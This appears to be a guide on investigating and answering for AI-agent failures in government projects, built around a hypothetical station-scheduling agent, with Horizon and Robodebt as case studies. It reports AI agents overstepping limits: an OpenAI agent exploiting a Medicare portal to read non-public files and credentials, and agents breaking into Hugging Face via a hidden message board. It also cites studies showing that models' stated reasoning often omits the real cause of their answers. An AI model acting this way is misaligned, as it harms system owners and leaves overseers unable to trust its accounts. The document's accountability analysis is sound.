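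The same model, data and memory may not produce the same output twice. Language models usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Engineers can switch this randomness off, but the output may still vary. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, put one question to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. They traced the variation to servers processing requests in groups, because the size of the group slightly changes the arithmetic. They also wrote software that made all 1,000 answers identical, but it ran more slowly, and customers of ordinary commercial services may not be able to get it.

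A rerun is therefore evidence of what the agent tends to do, and investigators should do many. If the agent moves the crane in 97 of 100 reruns, the change was its normal behaviour and better testing would have revealed it. If it moves the crane in none of the 100, the change was unusual, but the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. At 120 changes a week, that rate would mean three or four such changes every week.

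### Why the agent's own explanation is not proof

Asking the agent why it moved the crane would be much easier. A language model will nearly always give a sensible answer, but the answer may not describe what caused the change.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and asked them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The rest of the time, a reader would have found a plausible argument that left out the actual cause.

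Another Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, examined the calculations inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer instead described the school method of carrying the one.

These were small tasks, and both teams used models that suppliers have since replaced. Written reasoning also seems to be more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave models hints that were too complicated to use without working them out in writing, and found that the reasoning nearly always revealed the hints. An agent's notes on resolving a clash between five crews are therefore probably better evidence than its one-line reason for moving a crane by a day, but most of the 90 changes were simple ones like the crane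 move.

The Digital Transformation Agency's rules for AI agents depend too much on explanations. Agencies must explain how an agent makes decisions, and the notes suggest recording its written "thinking process" for this purpose. But agencies only "should" keep the agent's prompts, inputs and outputs. Keeping these records ought to take priority over explaining decisions, because an investigator needs the inputs and outputs to test an explanation.

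To test an explanation for a decision, the investigator changes the supposed cause and reruns the agent. For example, if the agent wrote in its notes that it moved the crane because of a late delivery, the investigator can remove the delivery from the stored site report and run the case 100 times. If the agent still moves the crane in nearly every run, the late delivery was not the reason, or not the only one.

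### What the UK's transparency standard publishes

The public can look up some of the government's algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for public bodies, sets out what each record should contain. A record should start with a short summary for general readers. The longer part covers who owns the tool and who supplied it, what process it replaced, how its output enters a decision, how people review that output, and how the public can appeal. It also gives the model's version and performance, the data behind it, and known risks.

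The guidance includes a worked example of an imaginary council whose tool allocates about 3,000 secondary school places a year. A parent could learn from the published record that the allocation model is version 4.1, that a separate model estimates travel times, and that staff check the results and can override them. The record would not show what travel time the tool estimated for their own child, which rule kept the child from getting a place, or whether anyone looked at the case. The tool gives the council's staff an explanation of each allocation, but the standard does not call for the council to publish it.

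This is deliberate. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) describes a record's content as "tool-level information" and calls for one record per tool. The standard applies to central government tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. The policy's examples of tools that are normally out of scope include those that forecast rail use or staffing needs and one that automatically sends diary invitations.

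The station agent is a borderline case, because its changes affect contractors and a missed closure affects passengers. A department would probably consider it an internal planning tool that needs no record. Even if the department published one, readers would learn only that the agent can issue small changes by itself, and would find no information about the 90 it issued.

The standard can still help start an investigation because it gives the job title of the tool's senior responsible owner, who may not be the project's. Few records were published until recently. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months.

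### Following the £1.8m back to a person

Suppose an investigator starts with the finance staff's invoices for £1.8m of work that nobody remembers ordering. Each invoice has an instruction number. Ninety of those numbers lead to instructions that the agent issued by itself, changing the work that had to finish before the closure.

The investigator then has to establish that these changes moved the closure, since a slow contractor or bad weather might have moved it anyway. A planner takes the schedule from before the first change, adds everything that happened on site except the 90 changes, and recalculates. Without the changes, the work would have finished ten days early instead of eight days late. The first 50 changes used up the spare time, and the 51st, on the Thursday of the second week, made the booked dates impossible to meet. Nobody noticed, partly because it was the same kind of change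 as the 50th.

The agent's goal on those days was to fill idle time and avoid clashes between crews, and its instructions did not mention the closure. All 90 changes served that goal, so the agent did what people had configured it to do. It could make them without asking anyone because each cost less than £25,000, and its permissions did not cap the total. The supplier had suggested the £25,000 limit, and the project director had approved it.

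| Link in the chain | Record | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| From the £1.8m to the changes | Invoices with instruction numbers | Contractors' copies of their instructions |
| From the changes to the closure | Daily copies of the schedule | A slow reconstruction from site reports |
| From the changes to the goal | The agent's instructions, as worded then | The supplier's copy, if it kept one |
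| From the goal to the limit | The history of the agent's permissions | The changes themselves, none of which cost £25,000 or more |
| From the limit to the person who approved it | The signed approval and the advice behind it | People's memories |

The chain would break if the record of the approval were missing. An investigator has a fair chance of rebuilding the other records from something else. Without the approval, the investigator can show that the limit was badly designed but not who knew it. The supplier might say that it warned the director that the agent judged each change separately, and the director might say that nobody mentioned it. Without knowing which account is true, the department could not fairly discipline the director or make a strong claim against the supplier.

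A one-page record written on the day would have been enough. It would have stated the limit, when the director would review it, what the supplier said about fixed dates, and the most the agent could commit each week through the 40 changes it issued without approval. That weekly total was almost £1m, and seeing it might have given the director a reason not to sign.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

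The Post Office scandal shows what can happen when the supplier holds the records. The government-owned Post Office began using Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. By 2015 the courts had convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office had brought most of the prosecutions itself.

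The sub-postmasters could see their own transactions, but Fujitsu held the detailed audit data and knew about many of the faults. The Post Office needed that data to examine a shortfall properly, but in many cases it did not request it. For years it also wrongly denied that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal began quashing large numbers of convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by legislation in 2024.

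A rule of evidence made the imbalance worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, partly because it was a burden in routine cases. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. A sub-postmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence of a fault, which Fujitsu held.

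Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. The presumption still applied when the call for views closed, and a department's lawyers should check whether Parliament has changed it since.

The presumption is a rule for courts, and a project inquiry does not have to follow it. On the station, the contractors are in the weaker position. If the agent's log contains an instruction that a contractor denies receiving, the department should check the message server before assuming the contractor is wrong. It can do this only if it has its own copy of the records, which is why the contract terms on logs matter.

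### What to do after a failure

The order of the steps matters because some of them can spoil others.

1. Halt the system. Remove the agent's power to act, but do not delete or reinstall anything. Return to the last schedule that a planner approved, and have people make the urgent changes.
2. Preserve the records. Copy the logs, memory, instructions, permissions and schedules, along with staff emails about the agent. Ask the supplier in writing to do the same and to keep that version of the model available.
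3. Tell those affected. Contractors need to know which instructions still stand, and train operators need to know that the closure is in doubt.
4. Establish the causes, including the human decisions that made the failure possible.
5. Answer to the proper forum.
6. Repair the harm and the fault, then test the repair before switching the agent back on.

People under pressure tend to jump from the first step to the last. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports that before the break-in, its security team had removed exposed passwords and rebuilt a server. The rebuild wiped a message board that the agents had been using to communicate, and the company had not yet understood what the board meant. The repair was sensible, but copying the server first would have preserved the evidence.

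Whoever investigates the causes should not have chosen the agent, set its limits or sold it. An outside reviewer is not enough if the organisation under review decides what the reviewer may examine. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in three researchers from two nonprofits. Fortune (2026) reports that the company set the terms and limited the review to roughly the week of the breach. A similarly limited review of the station could cover the three weeks of harmful changes but leave out the day the director approved the limit.

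The proper forum depends on the harm. The SRO answers for the £1.8m and the delay to the accounting officer and, on a major project, to Parliament. If the agent had exposed personal data, the department would normally have 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. A contractor who lost money would use the dispute procedure in the contract. One failure may involve all three, and the explanations given in each should be consistent.

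Repairing a failure includes helping the people it harmed. Correcting the limit does not help a small contractor who sent a crew to the wrong place twice and is still waiting for payment.

### The agent that opened files on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent got into an Australian government website, though no one had told it to. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had asked it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it tried another agency's data without success, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server carry out its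 instructions, and it read both public and non-public files.

Most of the dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on emails and messages that the government later gave to Parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
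| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary committee | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 144 |
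| 23 November | The government releases the emails and messages | 157 |

OpenAI was slow to report the breach, and it sent its notice to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff found the email almost 36 hours later. They first rated the incident low-impact, and nine days passed before it reached Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office. At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited so that it could understand more of the facts, but had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to examine why the government's own systems had missed it.

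The facts in an early notice can be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys), and a briefing prepared for the minister on 18 September repeated this. By the end of the month, according to Anews, the company said that the model had accessed credentials, but still no patient records. The number of organisations involved also rose, from four in late September to at least five by the hearing. A first notice should therefore separate what the sender has checked from what it has not, and the recipient should compare the notice with its own logs, as Services Australia had begun to do by 18 September.

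As with the agent at the station, people gave this agent a reasonable goal and did not effectively rule out a harmful method. However, nobody in the Australian government had bought this agent or set its limits, so no responsibility matrix for a government project would have included it. The agency answered for the security of its portal and for how it handled the notice. OpenAI answered for the agent, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologised for both the access and its response.

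It is less clear whether OpenAI has been held accountable in the full sense, which includes possible consequences. The company explained itself and a committee questioned it in public. But the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government now plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on AI companies that fail to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government will also consider a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

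None of this is law yet. The recommendation on compulsory reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" it. Until such a law exists, a department can learn from an AI company's delay but may be unable to penalise it. A project with a public website should at least have someone who reads its security mailbox every day and knows whom to call.

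### Robodebt had no learning system

Australia's Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) ran Robodebt, a scheme that used automation to claim back welfare payments. The scheme began in 2015 and ended after a court case in 2019. Robodebt shows that accountability can break down even when a system is simple enough for anyone to check by hand.

The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It compared this average with the income the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income for the second half. Her yearly income was A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight on average. The software would count A$500 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, or A$6,500 in total. She would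 receive a debt notice unless she could disprove this with old payslips.

The calculation followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so it gave the same result every time. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. The scheme still went ahead, and raised about A$1.7bn in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Officials could read the rule and had the legal advice in writing, so better records of the software would not have helped much. The scheme needed someone with power over it who would act on the warning.

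A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, reported in 2023. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had between them broken the civil service code of conduct 97 times. Those who had left could no longer face penalties at work. An SRO should not assume that a simpler tool removes the problem. On the station, a scheduler with a written rule to fill every idle day could have displaced the closure just as easily, and a planner who raised the alarm would still have needed the director to listen.

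### Learning from a failure and answering for it

A review that aims to prevent the next failure needs people to admit mistakes, and they are more likely to do so if it will not end their careers. For this reason, the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch does not assign blame or liability. The Australian Government (2024) created a Cyber Incident Review Board, whose reviews of serious cyber incidents are also meant to avoid finding fault. The law restricts how information that an organisation gives the board can be used in legal proceedings, and it prohibits disclosing draft reports.

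But passengers whose trains did not run, and taxpayers who lost £1.8m, can reasonably expect a named person to explain the failure publicly. A review that protects everyone can look like a cover-up, and sometimes it may be one. After the Medicare breach, the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia also helped carry out the review. The agency may have learned a great deal, but without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

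Recommendations are also easier to accept than to carry out. In 2024, Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) on how it handles cyber incidents. Two years later, it learned of this incident only through an email from OpenAI.

The two aims conflict mainly over what people say in interviews. If the planner admits noticing the slipping dates and telling nobody, the review needs that admission, and a disciplinary panel would want it too. The department could promise not to use interviews in disciplinary cases unless someone lied, hid evidence or knowingly took a serious risk. It should make no such promise about logs, approvals and emails that existed before the failure. The SRO can then use those records to give the committee a full account of who decided what, without revealing what the planner said in confidence.

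Under this compromise, someone who deserves blame may escape it if the only evidence is their own admission. That will happen less often when the earlier records are better. For example, a signed approval for the £25,000 limit establishes who approved it without a confession from the director.
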